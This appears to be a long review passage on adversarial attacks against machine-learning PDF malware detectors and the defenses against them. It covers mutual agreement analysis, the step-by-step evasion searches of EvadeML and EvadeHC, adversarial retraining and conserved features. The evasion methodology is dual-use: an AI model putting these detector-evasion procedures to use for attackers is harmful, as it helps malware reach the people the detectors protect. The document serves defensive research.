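The attack with embedded PDFs succeeds because the malicious PDF sits in a compressed stream, which PDFrate does not unpack. Almost every feature value therefore comes from the benign file around it. All the trees receive the same feature vector, so most of them classify the file as benign. Adding trees or choosing a better threshold cannot fix this, because the feature vector contains too little information about the malicious PDF.

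All the files in this attack contained the same malicious PDF. When Smutz and Stavrou extracted it and submitted it separately, the Contagio detector scored it 97.6% and the University detector scored it 100%. They point out that PDFrate usually runs inside a larger system that extracts embedded files first. Extraction would stop this attack, but it is a separate defense from mutual agreement.

The other two reverse-mimicry attacks left traces of the payload in features that PDFrate extracts, and none of their files got past the University detector. This detector had more training data. Smutz and Stavrou had also retrained it after Maiorca and colleagues submitted their files to the PDFrate website, which may explain part of its advantage.

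### Choosing the threshold

A wider uncertain range catches more evasive files but also flags more benign ones. Smutz and Stavrou measured this trade-off for the University detector, using the network traffic and the 100 mimicry files made with full knowledge of the Contagio detector.

| Threshold for A | Uncertain range of votes | Benign files uncertain | Benign files labelled malicious | Evasive files labelled benign |
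|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0% | 0.150% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 45–55% | 0.059% | 0.128% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 40–60% | 0.147% | 0.103% | 31% |
| 0.3 | 35–65% | 0.256% | 0.083% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 30–70% | 0.342% | 0.071% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 25–75% | 0.456% | 0.055% | 7% |
| 0.7 | 15–85% | 0.825% | 0.029% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 10–90% | 1.27% | 0.026% | 0% |

A threshold of 0.3 would have caught most of the evasive files and flagged about 255 of the 99,727 benign files as uncertain. Raising it to 0.5 catches 5 more of the 100 evasive files and flags about 200 more benign ones. For this attack, 0.4 worked as well as 0.5 and flagged a quarter fewer benign files.

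The share of files marked as uncertain depends heavily on which files the detector receives. At a threshold of 0.8, no evasive file passed as benign, and only 1.27% of the benign network files were uncertain. On the VirusTotal collection, the same detector marked 22.6% of all files as uncertain at the same threshold.

### An ensemble of support vector machines

When Smutz and Stavrou repeated the GD-KDE attack, which targets SVMs, a single SVM put the altered files' average probability of being malicious at only 8.9%. Low confidence could not have been used to detect the attack, because the SVM's wrong classifications had high confidence.

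They then built an ensemble of 100 SVMs, each with one vote, to find out what makes disagreement informative. In one set of experiments, each SVM learned from a random subset of the features (feature bagging). In another, each SVM used all the features but only a random subset of the training files. The table shows how many of 100 files in each group the ensemble handled correctly. For the GD-KDE files, both "malicious" and "uncertain" count as correct.

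| Each SVM learned from | Unaltered malicious | Unaltered benign | GD-KDE, F | GD-KDE, FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of features | 100 | 2 | 100 | 99 |
| 7.5% of features | 99 | 41 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% of features | 98 | 93 | 99 | 92 |
| 12.5% of features | 98 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| 12.5% of training files | 86 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% of training files | 92 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| All features and files | 98 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

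Sampling the training files did not help against the attack. SVMs trained on different files but the same features apparently made the same mistakes. With feature bagging, an attacker has to imitate benign files across nearly the whole feature set, because each small group of features has its own SVM. Smutz and Stavrou conclude that even redundant features can make evasion harder. Zhang and colleagues, in contrast, had tried to improve robustness by selecting fewer features.

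But the ensemble worked only when the share of features given to each SVM fell within a narrow range. At 7.5%, it recognized fewer than half of the benign files, and at 12.5% it missed nearly all the evasive ones. Smutz and Stavrou found the right proportion by testing it on the GD-KDE files, which a defender facing an unknown attack can't do. They saw no similar need to tune PDFrate's random forest, though they left its settings for future study.

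With the best settings, the ensemble still classified 3 GD-KDE files in scenario F and 8 in scenario FT as benign, and it marked 7 of 100 unaltered benign files as uncertain. At that rate, a mail server that receives 99,700 benign files would have to set aside almost 7,000 of them.

Smutz and Stavrou argue that GD-KDE becomes infeasible against such an ensemble because it has no single predictable boundary to attack. However, Mimicus had computed the GD-KDE attacks against a single SVM. An attacker could instead train a similar ensemble and lower its members' average score, which would change smoothly, as the SVM's score does. Smutz and Stavrou did not test this.

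They also considered attacks of this kind impractical against random forests because the forests' boundaries are very complex. Yet Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, had already shown how to compute the smallest change that alters a forest's classification. They found random forests extremely easy to evade in a test on images of digits. Such a feature-space attack doesn't by itself produce a working PDF. It would also have to make three quarters of the trees classify the file as benign, rather than half, to get past mutual agreement analysis.

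### What to do with uncertain files

The uncertain label prevents harm only if something else decides whether the file is safe. If the operator delivers uncertain files, the evasive ones reach their targets. If the operator blocks them all, the method is the same as lowering the ordinary threshold from 50% to 25% of the votes. On the network traffic, this would have raised the University detector's false positive rate from 0.150% to 0.51%, and the Contagio detector's from 0.244% to 1.66%. Evans accordingly listed the method as "Adjust Threshold" in a 2017 lecture, *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

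Smutz and Stavrou intended the uncertain files to get a second, different analysis, by hand or in a sandbox. Ordinary traffic contains few such files, so this analysis can be much slower than PDFrate. They compare this arrangement to a spam filter's quarantine folder. The final result then depends on the second analysis, and a sandbox can also miss malware.

### Attackers who know about the uncertain range

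All nine attacks were older than the defense, so their designers had no reason to aim for a score below 25%. The mimicry attack sought low scores, but only through a limited search. The 33 files that passed in scenario FTC are therefore a lower limit on what an attacker with full knowledge could achieve.

*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016), presented at the same conference as Smutz and Stavrou's method, introduced EvadeML. Its genetic search continues until a variant of the malicious file scores below 50% and still behaves maliciously in a sandbox. It succeeded for all 500 starting files against the Mimicus reconstruction of PDFrate. The target score can be changed, so an attacker who knows about the uncertain range could keep searching until the score falls below 25%. This would be harder, and the success rate at 50% does not show how often it would work.

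No published paper appears to report such an adaptive attack on mutual agreement analysis for PDFs. The backup slides of Smutz and Stavrou's conference talk include charts of both detectors' scores on EvadeML files, but the search that produced those files targeted the old cutoff.

Smutz and Stavrou advise operators to hide the exact scores, since attackers can use them to see whether a change helped. This makes a search harder but still possible. The attack in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017), also tested on the Mimicus reconstruction, needs only the detector's final decision. Attackers learn slightly more from a detector with an uncertain label than from an ordinary one, because a change from "malicious" to "uncertain" means the file is getting closer to a "benign" label. If the training data are public, attackers can also train a copy of the detector and read the scores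 from that.

Experiments with other types of data show that evasive samples can leave the uncertain range. Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, tested several ways to recognize evasive samples. One of their scores, called ambiguity, equals 1 − A when the predicted probability is the share of votes. It reliably detected samples with the smallest change that altered the prediction, since these lie just across the boundary. It usually became less reliable as the changes grew. On a dataset of speech sounds, the average ambiguity was 0.017 for normal samples and 0.68 for the smallest changes, but only 0.008 for changes about five times as large, so the ensemble was more confident about these evasive samples than about normal ones. Exceptions included two datasets on which ambiguity still detected most of the strongly altered samples made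 to evade a random forest.

None of the eight datasets consisted of PDFs, although two concerned spam. The results therefore show a general weakness of measuring disagreement, but not how often real PDF malware could exploit it. The work apparently led to *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Perini and colleagues, 2023).

Devos and colleagues proposed a different score, based on which end point, or leaf, a sample reaches in each tree. A forest of 1,000 trees therefore describes a sample by a list of 1,000 leaves. The score counts the leaves that differ between this list and that of the most similar training sample with the same predicted label. A file could get nearly unanimous votes and still stand out because it reached an unusual combination of leaves. The score worked about equally well for small and large changes. It would probably not help against an embedded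 PDF that PDFrate cannot read, however, because the feature vector of such a file resembles that of a benign one.

Liu, Lou and colleagues (2021) developed a related defense for PDFs in *A Novel Adversarial Example Detection Method for Malicious PDFs*. In a talk about it, Liu described 700 models, made by varying the training of six common types of classifier. If the original detector labels a file benign but too many of these models label it malicious, the system treats the file as evasive. This assumes that a file designed to fool one model will often fail to fool others. An attacker who designs a file against many models at once would undermine that assumption. In their tests, the models reversed the original detector's verdict much more often for evasive files than for benign ones, and detection took slightly longer than with other detectors.

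Another approach makes the ensemble's answers less predictable. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) train models on different sets of features, as in feature bagging, and use a random selection of the models for each query. The same file can then get different answers, so an attacker has more trouble telling whether a change helped. The researchers measure robustness by the number of queries an attacker needs, but tested the method on synthetic data, not PDFs.

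## 2016–2019: retraining against automated evasion

The vaccination defense of 2012 trained PDFrate on simulated attacks that hardly worked on real PDFs. EvadeML was a better source of training examples because it automatically produces evasive files and checks that each one still works. Two groups used it to retrain detectors. One measured false positive rates of up to 85%, while the other found almost no loss of accuracy.

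### How EvadeML works

EvadeML needs a malicious PDF, a few benign PDFs, a sandbox and a detector that returns a score. It doesn't need to know exactly which features the detector uses. Xu and colleagues ran the search in a loop:

1. The program makes 48 variants of the malicious file. It changes each object with a probability of 10%, either by deleting it, replacing it or inserting another object after it. The new objects come from three benign files that the detector scored as especially harmless.
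2. The Cuckoo sandbox opens each variant and records which web addresses and hosts it tries to contact. A variant that no longer behaves like the original file counts as broken.
3. The detector scores the variants. For PDFrate, the fitness of a working variant is 0.5 minus its score, so a positive fitness means that the file passes as benign. Broken variants get the lowest possible fitness.
4. If no working variant passes, the program keeps the fittest ones. It replaces broken variants with the original file, the best variant so far or the best one from the previous round. It then returns to step 1, for up to 20 generations.

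The program also stores successful sequences of changes and tries them on other malicious files. This saves a lot of time because many sequences work on more than one file. One sequence of 85 changes got 198 of the 500 starting files past SL2013.

EvadeML found evasive versions of all 500 files for both PDFrate and SL2013. (Xu and colleagues call SL2013 Hidost, but they used the support vector machine from 2013.) On one desktop computer, the search took almost six days for PDFrate (16 minutes per file) and about two days for SL2013 (5 minutes per file). The sandbox, which could check about 1,000 files an hour, took up most of this time.

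Some files needed very little change. Inserting pages from a benign document into one malicious file raised its font count from 0 to 70 and lowered its PDFrate score from 0.998 to 0.43. A single change that added pages was enough for 162 of the 500 files. Evading SL2013 usually required changing a file's structural paths, but SL2013's developers had overestimated how hard evasion would be. In their test, the strongest mimicry attack they could think of increased the number of missed files only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. That attack could only add content. EvadeML can also delete content, but deletion was not always necessary, since 761 of the 2,859 files it produced that evaded SL2013 only had features added.

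However, the reported success rate against SL2013 was too high. Xu and colleagues had reported a detection rate of 0% under EvadeML, but when Tong and colleagues repeated the attack on 100 files, SL2013 still detected 16 of them. Tong and colleagues traced the difference to a bug in EvadeML's feature extraction, since fixed in the GitHub version, that had made the program evaluate the wrong feature vectors. The bug might also explain why SL2013 recognized only 502 of the 1,384 unaltered malicious files that Xu and colleagues considered as starting points, although it had missed only 0.56% of malware in its developers' test.

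### EvadeHC: evasion without scores

Xu and colleagues thought that hiding the detector's scores might make their search infeasible, but warned that attackers could get around this by attacking a different detector. Variants made to evade SL2013 also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 starting files, while variants made to evade PDFrate also evaded SL2013 for only two.

EvadeHC, the attack that Dang, Huang and Chang introduced in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, doesn't need scores at all. To measure progress, it applies a long series of random changes to a malicious file and looks for two points:

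- m, the number of changes after which the file stops working
- r, the number of changes after which the detector first accepts it

If r is smaller than m, the detector accepts the file while it still works, and the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, m − r measures how far the attack is from success. In one example with SL2013, a file typically stopped working after 42 changes, but the detector accepted it only after 60, so m − r was −18.

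EvadeHC tries 20 random series of changes at a time and keeps the five with the highest m − r. It follows each of these three quarters of the way to the point where the file breaks, then starts new series from there. It assumes that further changes never repair a broken file or make the detector reject an accepted one, so it can find m and r by binary search instead of checking every step.

EvadeHC also evaded both detectors with all 500 files. Dang and colleagues then made the detectors stricter, limited each attack to 2,500 queries per file, and made the comparison fairer by no longer letting EvadeML reuse successful sequences. With PDFrate's rejection threshold lowered from 0.5 to 0.35, EvadeHC succeeded for 35% of the files and EvadeML for 26%. Against a stricter SL2013, the rates were 62% and 50%. EvadeHC probably did better because it also uses information from the sandbox about how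 close a file is to breaking, while EvadeML only uses whether it has broken.

Hiding scores is therefore a weak defense, but a stricter cutoff can make evasion considerably harder for an attacker with a limited number of queries. It doesn't rule evasion out. *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces* (Evans, 2017) showed variants that EvadeML found with a cutoff of 0.25, the lower end of the uncertain range in Smutz and Stavrou's mutual agreement analysis.

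### The source of the 85% figure

Xu and colleagues were skeptical of retraining in their 2016 paper because it is expensive and attackers could submit misleading files to corrupt the training data. Their group tried it anyway, and Evans, a co-author, presented the results in several talks.

The best-known result comes from a citation by Chen and colleagues. They wrote in 2020 that adversarial retraining on the Contagio dataset had increased the false positive rate to as much as 85%, and they gave this as a reason to look for a different training method. Their source was the slides of a talk that Evans gave in June 2017, *Adversarial Machine Learning: Are We Playing the Wrong Game?* One slide lists these false positive rates:

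| Detector | "Genome" files | Benign Contagio files |
|---|---|---|
| Original Hidost | 0% | 0% |
| After the first retraining | 78% | 30% |
| After the second retraining | 85% | 53% |

The 2016 version of Hidost, which uses a random forest, had a false positive rate of 85% on the "Genome" files after two rounds of retraining against EvadeML. The rate on the benign Contagio files was 53%, so the description by Chen and colleagues isn't quite accurate.

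The slide doesn't define "Genome", but Xu and colleagues use "external genome" for the benign objects that EvadeML inserts into malicious files, so the column probably refers to benign files that supplied such objects. It must cover more than the three files used in the 2016 attack, since three files can't produce a rate of 78% or 85%.

An earlier talk supports this reading. In November 2016, Evans (2016), in *Classifiers Under Attack*, compared two ways of retraining the same detector, with and without additional benign files:

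| | Original Hidost | Retrained without new benign files | Retrained with new benign files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the test set | 99.83% | 99.83% | 99.83% |
| False positive rate on benign samples | 0% | 77% | 0% |
| Success rate of evasion | 100% | 49% | 100% |

Accuracy on the test set stayed the same even when the false positive rate on the "benign samples" rose to 77%, so those samples must have been mostly separate from the test set.

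The table also suggests how the false alarms arose. An evasive file contains objects copied from benign files. A detector trained on many such files labelled malicious, but on few benign files with the same objects, may treat the objects as signs of malware and flag the benign files they came from. Adding those benign files to the training data corrects this, but it can also make the objects useful for evasion again. In the November experiment, the false positive rate returned to 0% and the attack succeeded every time.

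By February 2017, Evans's group had reached a better compromise by retraining the detector with evasive variants and all the benign files available to the attacker. *Classifiers Under Attack* (Evans, 2017) reports an evasion rate of 11% and a false positive rate of 7%. That false positive rate was far below 85%, but still too high for ordinary mail traffic. The slides don't explain why this version resisted most attacks when the similar one from November had resisted none.

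In his September 2017 talk, Evans also reported that only 8 of Hidost's several thousand features were robust, including /OpenAction/JS, /Names/JavaScript and /Pages. A classifier limited to these features was robust but had many false positives, probably because harmless documents also have pages and can contain scripts.

### Iterative retraining step by step

Tong and colleagues wanted to know whether a detector has to learn from real evasive files, or whether feature vectors made by a much faster mathematical attack are good enough. They used the same procedure for both:

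1. Train the detector on ordinary files.
2. Attack the detector, starting from malicious files in the training data.
3. Add the resulting feature vectors to the training data with the label malicious, leave out duplicates, and train the detector again.
4. Return to step 2 until the attack finds no new evasive samples or a set number of rounds is over.

In each round of retraining, the attack targets the newly trained detector, so the new examples show where it is still weak. Vaccination, an earlier defense, used examples of a fixed attack.

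The training data consisted of 5,586 malicious and 4,476 benign Contagio files. Tong and colleagues randomly chose 40 of the 400 EvadeML starting files that were not reserved for testing and used them for retraining with EvadeML.

They used so few partly to save time. A search with 48 variants and 20 generations can require 960 sandbox checks for a single file, which would take almost an hour on the computer that Xu and colleagues used. Tong and colleagues also say the small number is realistic because most malware in circulation isn't designed to evade a particular detector.

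SL2013 needed ten rounds of retraining before EvadeML could no longer produce an evasive version of any of the 40 files. The early rounds helped little, and EvadeML began to fail often only after the sixth. Ten rounds with 40 files add at most 400 evasive samples, compared with the 5,586 malicious files already in the training data. Giving EvadeML more generations in the final test made almost no difference.

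### Retraining on feature vectors

The faster method is a feature-space attack. It looks for a vector x that minimizes

Q(x) = f(x) + λc(x_M, x)

Here x_M is the feature vector of the original malicious file, and f(x) is the detector's score, which is positive for malicious files. The term c(x_M, x) is the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors. If all features are binary, this is the number of features the attack changed. The parameter λ sets the penalty for each change, so a smaller λ means a stronger attacker.

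For example, suppose λ is 0.05 and changing one feature from 0 to 1 lowers the score by 0.2. The penalty for the change is 0.05, so Q falls by 0.15 and the attack keeps the change. A change that lowers the score by only 0.02 would raise Q by 0.03, so the attack discards it. If λ were 0.005, the second change would lower Q by 0.015, and the attack would keep it too.

Gradient attacks are poorly suited to yes/no features, which cannot change by small amounts. Tong and colleagues therefore used a coordinate-wise search, which sets one randomly chosen feature at a time to the value that minimizes Q, until no single change lowers Q. The result may not be the best possible vector, because sometimes only a combination of changes would help, so they repeated the search from several random starting points.

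The formula penalizes removing /OpenAction/JS, which the malware may need, as much as removing /Metadata. The detector is therefore also trained on vectors that no working malicious file would have.

### Detection rates under EvadeML

Tong and colleagues tested four support vector machine detectors. Two used PDFrate's 135 documented features, one with their real values and the other with yes/no values that record only whether each feature is zero. The table shows how many of the 100 test files each detector still caught when EvadeML attacked it.

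| Detector | Number of features | Before retraining | Retrained on EvadeML files | Retrained on feature vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 | 16% | 96% | 62% |
| Hidost | 961 | 2% | 98% | 70% |
| PDFrate, real values | 135 | 2% | 96% | 100% |
| PDFrate, yes/no values | 135 | 100% | not needed | 100% |

Retraining on EvadeML files made every vulnerable detector highly resistant to EvadeML. Retraining on feature vectors, which is faster, was enough for PDFrate, but SL2013 still missed 38 of the 100 files and Hidost missed 30. It is therefore not a reliable substitute for retraining on real files, at least for detectors that use structural paths. Tong and colleagues later closed most of this gap by preventing the feature-vector attack from changing features that the malware needs.

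Hidost was easier to evade than SL2013 before retraining, although its developers had merged similar paths partly to make evasion harder.

The result for PDFrate with yes/no values surprised Tong and colleagues. It likely occurred in part because yes/no values limit the effect of adding content. Adding 70 fonts changes a real-valued font count much more than adding one does, but a yes/no feature changes from 0 to 1 in both cases. A detector that resists EvadeML still isn't necessarily robust, as Xu and colleagues had themselves warned, because another method might find evasive files.

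The same caution applies to the detection rates of 96% and 98%. The 100 test files were new to the detectors, but the detectors had been retrained on the same attack, EvadeML. EvadeML also took its benign objects from the same source files in training and testing, so the detectors may have learned to recognize some of these objects. The retrained detectors were much less robust against other attacks.

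### The cost in false alarms

Tong and colleagues measured how much retraining worsened classification of 5,276 malicious and 4,459 benign files that no attack had altered. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate, and the area under it is the probability that a random malicious file gets a higher score than a random benign one.

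| Detector | AUC after retraining on EvadeML files | AUC after retraining on feature vectors | Loss from retraining on feature vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | almost unchanged | above 99% | larger with λ = 0.005 than with 0.05 |
| Hidost | above 99.9% | above 99% | lower detection at false positive rates under 1% |
| PDFrate, real values | above 99.99% | just under 99% | lower detection, especially at false positive rates under 1.5% |
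| PDFrate, yes/no values | not retrained | about 99.9% | slightly lower detection at very low false positive rates |

Retraining on EvadeML files barely reduced performance by this measure, and at false positive rates close to zero, Hidost detected more malware than before. Retraining on feature vectors hurt detection more than the AUC suggests, because the losses were concentrated at the low false positive rates that matter in practice.

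For SL2013, λ = 0.005 gave slightly more robustness than λ = 0.05 but noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary files. Training against a stronger simulated attacker can therefore make a detector less accurate on ordinary files while doing little to stop a real attack.

### Why the two groups got such different results

Both groups retrained detectors against EvadeML, but Evans's group used a random forest, while Tong and colleagues used support vector machines. Tong and colleagues added at most 40 evasive samples per round to about 10,000 ordinary ones. Evans's slides don't give the corresponding numbers, but a larger share of evasive files could have made his group's detector much more likely to label files malicious.

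The choice of benign test files probably explains part of the difference. The 85% seems to apply to files that had supplied objects for the attack, which are the most likely to trigger false alarms. Tong and colleagues tested only on benign Contagio files, while EvadeML took its objects from other documents, so their test would not have shown whether their detectors had also learned to flag those documents.

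This can't explain why Evans's detector also flagged 53% of the benign Contagio files. Part of the reason may be that the two groups used different measures. A false positive rate depends on the cutoff, while the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If retraining raised every file's score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but a fixed cutoff would flag many more benign files. Tong and colleagues' curves show that a suitable cutoff exists for their retrained detectors, but not how many false alarms the default cutoff would cause. An operator could choose a new cutoff after each round of retraining, using benign files left out of training.

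It is also unclear whether the bug in EvadeML's feature extraction affected the experiments of Evans's group. Neither group varied these factors one at a time, so their individual effects are unknown. The 85% figure is a poor estimate of how much retraining usually harms a detector, since the same group also reported a rate of 7% for a version trained with more benign files. Chen and colleagues also retrained several neural networks on altered feature vectors, and at least 99.8% of the files that these networks flagged in an ordinary test were malicious.

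## 2019: fixing the features that malware needs

Retraining on feature vectors only partly protected SL2013 and Hidost against EvadeML, probably because the simulated attack could delete even the script that made a file malicious. At the USENIX Security conference in August 2019, Tong and colleagues presented a correction that identified the features malware needs and kept the simulated attack from changing them.

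### Conserved features

*How Robust is Robust ML?* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017), another version of the same paper, defines a conserved feature as one that an attacker cannot change on its own without breaking the malicious function. In a file that starts a script when it opens, /OpenAction/JS and /OpenAction/S are conserved because they belong to the objects that hold the code. The path /Type is not conserved, since the attack works without it. The conference slides by Tong and colleagues add a second kind, paths to objects whose removal breaks the PDF itself.

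Statistics from the training data are a poor guide to which features malware needs. In one experiment, Tong and colleagues let the simulated attack change any feature, with a penalty of 0.5 for changing features at least as common in malicious files as in benign ones and 0.05 for changing the others. After retraining with these penalties, SL2013 detected only 10% of the EvadeML files, compared with 16% before any retraining and 62% after retraining with equal penalties.

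According to Tong and colleagues, many features typical of malware come from attackers' laziness. For example, a malicious PDF may have no author name because nobody bothered to enter one. The missing name helps a detector on ordinary files, but an attacker can easily add a name. To find out which features a malicious file needs, one has to change the file and see whether it still works.

### Testing one object at a time

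The procedure uses a modified version of pdfrw, a program that reads and writes PDFs, and the Cuckoo sandbox. For each malicious file, it has three steps:

1. The program deletes one object and saves the rest as a new PDF. If several objects share a structural path, it deletes all of them, so that the value of the feature changes from 1 to 0.
2. Cuckoo opens the new file. If it still detects malicious behavior, the path is not conserved. If not, the path becomes a candidate.
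3. The program restores the file, replaces the candidate object with one from a benign PDF, and runs Cuckoo again. If the malicious behavior is still there, the path is not conserved after all.

A path therefore counts as conserved only if deleting it and replacing it each stop the attack. Deletion and replacement are the two EvadeML operations that can break a file. Insertion does not need to be tested because it leaves the existing objects in place.

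Some paths cannot exist without others. Deleting /OpenAction also removes /OpenAction/JS and /OpenAction/S, so the program records these two as dependents of /OpenAction.

If the Cuckoo sandbox failed to trigger the malware for some unrelated reason, a path that the attacker could safely delete would look conserved. This risk is smaller because the starting files came from a set that Cuckoo recognized reliably.

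### Merging the results

Tong and colleagues ran this procedure on the same 40 Contagio files they used for retraining. Different malware needs different objects, so the files gave different sets of conserved features, but retraining required a single set for all 40 files.

The merging algorithm starts with every feature that at least one file needs. It then counts the files in which the feature is conserved and those in which it is not, and removes the feature if

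(files that do not need it) ≥ β × (files that need it)

Tong and colleagues set β to 3. Suppose an invented path, /Extra, occurs in 26 of the 40 files. If 6 files need it and 20 do not, the algorithm removes it, because 20 is more than 3 × 6 = 18. If 7 files need it and 19 do not, it stays, because 19 is less than 3 × 7 = 21. (With 6 and 18 files, the formal algorithm would remove the path, while the description in the text, which has "greater than", would keep it.)

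A feature thus stays if more than a quarter of the files that contain it need it. Tong and colleagues chose a value above 1 because they would rather protect a feature that some files can do without than let the simulated attack remove one that others need. When the algorithm removes a path, it also removes any paths that depend on it, so removing /Extra also removes /Extra/JS, whatever the count for /Extra/JS.

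For Hidost, the researchers translated SL2013's conserved paths with Hidost's own rules for merging similar paths. PDFrate has no structural paths, so they deleted each conserved path from a file and checked which of PDFrate's yes/no values changed from 1 to 0. They then merged the results for the 40 files with the same algorithm. Very few features remained:

| Detector | All features | Conserved features |
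|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 | /Pages, /OpenAction, /OpenAction/JS, /OpenAction/S, /Names, /Names/JavaScript, /Names/JavaScript/JS, /Names/JavaScript/Names |
| Hidost | 961 | the same paths without /OpenAction |
| PDFrate, yes/no values | 135 | count_box_other, count_javascript, count_js, count_page |

The last row lists PDFrate's own names for the features, such as count_js for /JS markers.

Evans also counted eight robust features in Hidost in 2017, and the three he named, /OpenAction/JS, /Names/JavaScript and /Pages, are all in this table. But both groups worked with EvadeML and the Contagio collection, so their agreement is little evidence about other malware. All the paths except /Pages lead to a script, which is consistent with a collection in which most malicious files exploited only JavaScript and /OpenAction. Malware that starts another program or carries an executable as an attachment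 would need different objects. A defender who expects such files would have to repeat the procedure with examples of them.

The method also works only for yes/no features. An attack may need a script to be present, but it doesn't need a particular font count or file size. Tong and colleagues left defining conserved features for real-valued detectors to future work, so their experiments with the real-valued version of PDFrate use none.

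### Why not use only the conserved features?

If an attacker cannot change these features, a detector could ignore all the others. Tong and colleagues trained a version of SL2013 on only the eight conserved features. EvadeML failed to get any of the 100 test files past this version, a result the researchers consider almost guaranteed by its design.

On ordinary files, however, its AUC was just under 95%, compared with over 99.9% for the full SL2013, and it did especially poorly at low false positive rates. Eight yes/no values can form at most 256 different vectors, so a harmless form that runs a script on opening can have the same vector as a malicious file. No classifier that uses only these values can then tell the two apart. Evans had reported many false positives for a similar detector.

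The researchers also let a standard statistical method choose eight features. They trained a linear support vector machine with a penalty that pushes the weights of less useful features to zero, and increased the penalty until only eight features were left. This detector had an AUC above 99% on ordinary files, but EvadeML evaded it easily. The method selects features that separate the training files well, without accounting for whether an attacker can change them.

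A usable detector therefore needs the other features for accuracy, but it also has to learn that they can't outweigh the conserved ones.

### Retraining with conserved features fixed

The new simulated attack minimizes the same function Q(x) as before, with one added condition:

x_i = x_M,i for every feature i in S

Here S is the set of conserved features, and x_M is the vector of the original malicious file. The condition keeps each conserved feature at its original value, while the attack can change all the others for a small penalty. The search method stays the same, except that it skips the features in S.

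Suppose the penalty λ for each change is 0.005, deleting /OpenAction/JS would lower the score by 0.6, and adding /Metadata would lower it by 0.1. The old attack would make both changes, because each lowers the score by more than the penalty. The resulting vector would have metadata and no script, like many benign files, so training on it as malicious could cause false alarms. The new attack can't delete /OpenAction/JS, so it would only add /Metadata. Training on its vector teaches the detector that metadata does not make a file with a script harmless.

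For SL2013, the attack stopped finding new evasive vectors after 220 rounds of retraining, which had added 4,461 vectors to the training data. Retraining on EvadeML files had taken only ten rounds, but about six days on two servers, because of the sandbox. With conserved features, the sandbox is needed only at the start, to find the features.

The table shows how many of the 100 test files each retrained detector caught when attacked with EvadeML. For the last column, Tong and colleagues fixed only the JavaScript features, which an expert might choose without running the procedure.

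| Detector | EvadeML files | Feature vectors, nothing fixed | Feature vectors, conserved features fixed | Feature vectors, JavaScript features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 96% | 62% | 87% | 100% |
| Hidost | 98% | 70% | 100% | 53% |

Tong and colleagues judge a simulated attack by how far a detector trained on it falls short of one trained on the real attack:

gap = max{u(h\*) − u(h̃), 0}

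Here u is the detection rate under EvadeML, h\* is the detector retrained on EvadeML files, and h̃ is the one retrained on feature vectors. Fixing the conserved features reduced the gap from 34 to 9 percentage points for SL2013 and from 28 to 0 for Hidost. PDFrate with yes/no values detected all 100 files with or without this change.

The expert's choice was better for SL2013 but much worse for Hidost, where fixing nothing worked better. The results do not show why, and an expert could hardly have predicted it, since the two detectors use closely related features. The automatic procedure never did worse than fixing nothing, so it is the safer choice, although two detectors are a small sample.

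The condition only approximates what a real attacker can do. Because all files share one set of conserved features, the simulated attack can still delete an object that a particular file needs. It also can't add a conserved feature that a file lacks, although a real attacker could easily add an entry such as /Names.

To reduce the first problem, Tong and colleagues added about 4,500 vectors after retraining SL2013. For each benign training file, they picked a random malicious file and combined the features of both, so the result had everything the malware needed along with the benign content. Training on these vectors raised SL2013's detection rate from 87% to 94%. The combined vectors can also contain conserved features from the benign file, so they may have helped with the second problem too.

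### Accuracy on ordinary files

Fixing the conserved features also made retraining on vectors less harmful to ordinary accuracy. SL2013 had an AUC of about 99.9%, close to its original value. Hidost had a similar AUC and detected more malware at false positive rates below 1% than it did when retrained with no features fixed. For PDFrate with yes/no values, the AUC rose from about 99.9% to over 99.99%, with the largest improvement at low false positive rates. One would expect this if the old training vectors without scripts had caused some of the false alarms.

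The detection rates of 87% and 100% apply to the detector's default cutoff of zero, because EvadeML succeeds when a file's score falls below it, while the AUC covers all cutoffs. An operator who raised the cutoff to avoid false alarms would also make evasion easier, so the detection rate under attack could be lower than the table shows.

### Attacks that the detectors had not seen

EvadeML was the main test, and it was also the source of the training data for some detectors. Tong and colleagues therefore tried five other attacks to see whether the detectors had become robust in general or had only learned to recognize EvadeML.

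The first was the mimicry attack from Mimicus, which works only against PDFrate. The researchers used Cuckoo to check the files because Wepawet, the service used in the original study, no longer existed. All retrained versions of PDFrate resisted this attack. Those retrained on feature vectors did slightly better than those retrained on EvadeML files.

For a harder test, they improved the mimicry attack and called the new version Mimicry+. The table gives the results for Mimicry+ and reverse mimicry from the charts in Tong and colleagues' slides. The slides call the detector in the last row only "structure-based", but it is probably Hidost, because the slides' other figures for this type of detector match Hidost's.

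| Attack | Detector | Retrained on EvadeML files | Retrained on feature vectors | Retrained with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry+ | PDFrate, real values | 6% | 100% | not applicable |
| Mimicry+ | PDFrate, yes/no values | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse mimicry | PDFrate, real values | 32% | 100% | not applicable |
| Reverse mimicry | PDFrate, yes/no values | 97% | 98% | 100% |
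| Reverse mimicry | Structure-based | 28% | 47% | 97% |

PDFrate with yes/no values already resisted EvadeML, so its figures in the third column are for the original detector, without any retraining.

After being retrained on EvadeML, the version of PDFrate with real values detected 96% of the files under that attack but only 6% under Mimicry+. Šrndić and Laskov had found the same failure with vaccination in 2014, but with a much weaker attack in training. The detector had probably learned to recognize the objects that EvadeML inserts without learning much about other benign content. Training on the feature-space attack protected PDFrate against a wider range of attacks, probably because that attack can use any combination of features.

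### MalGAN

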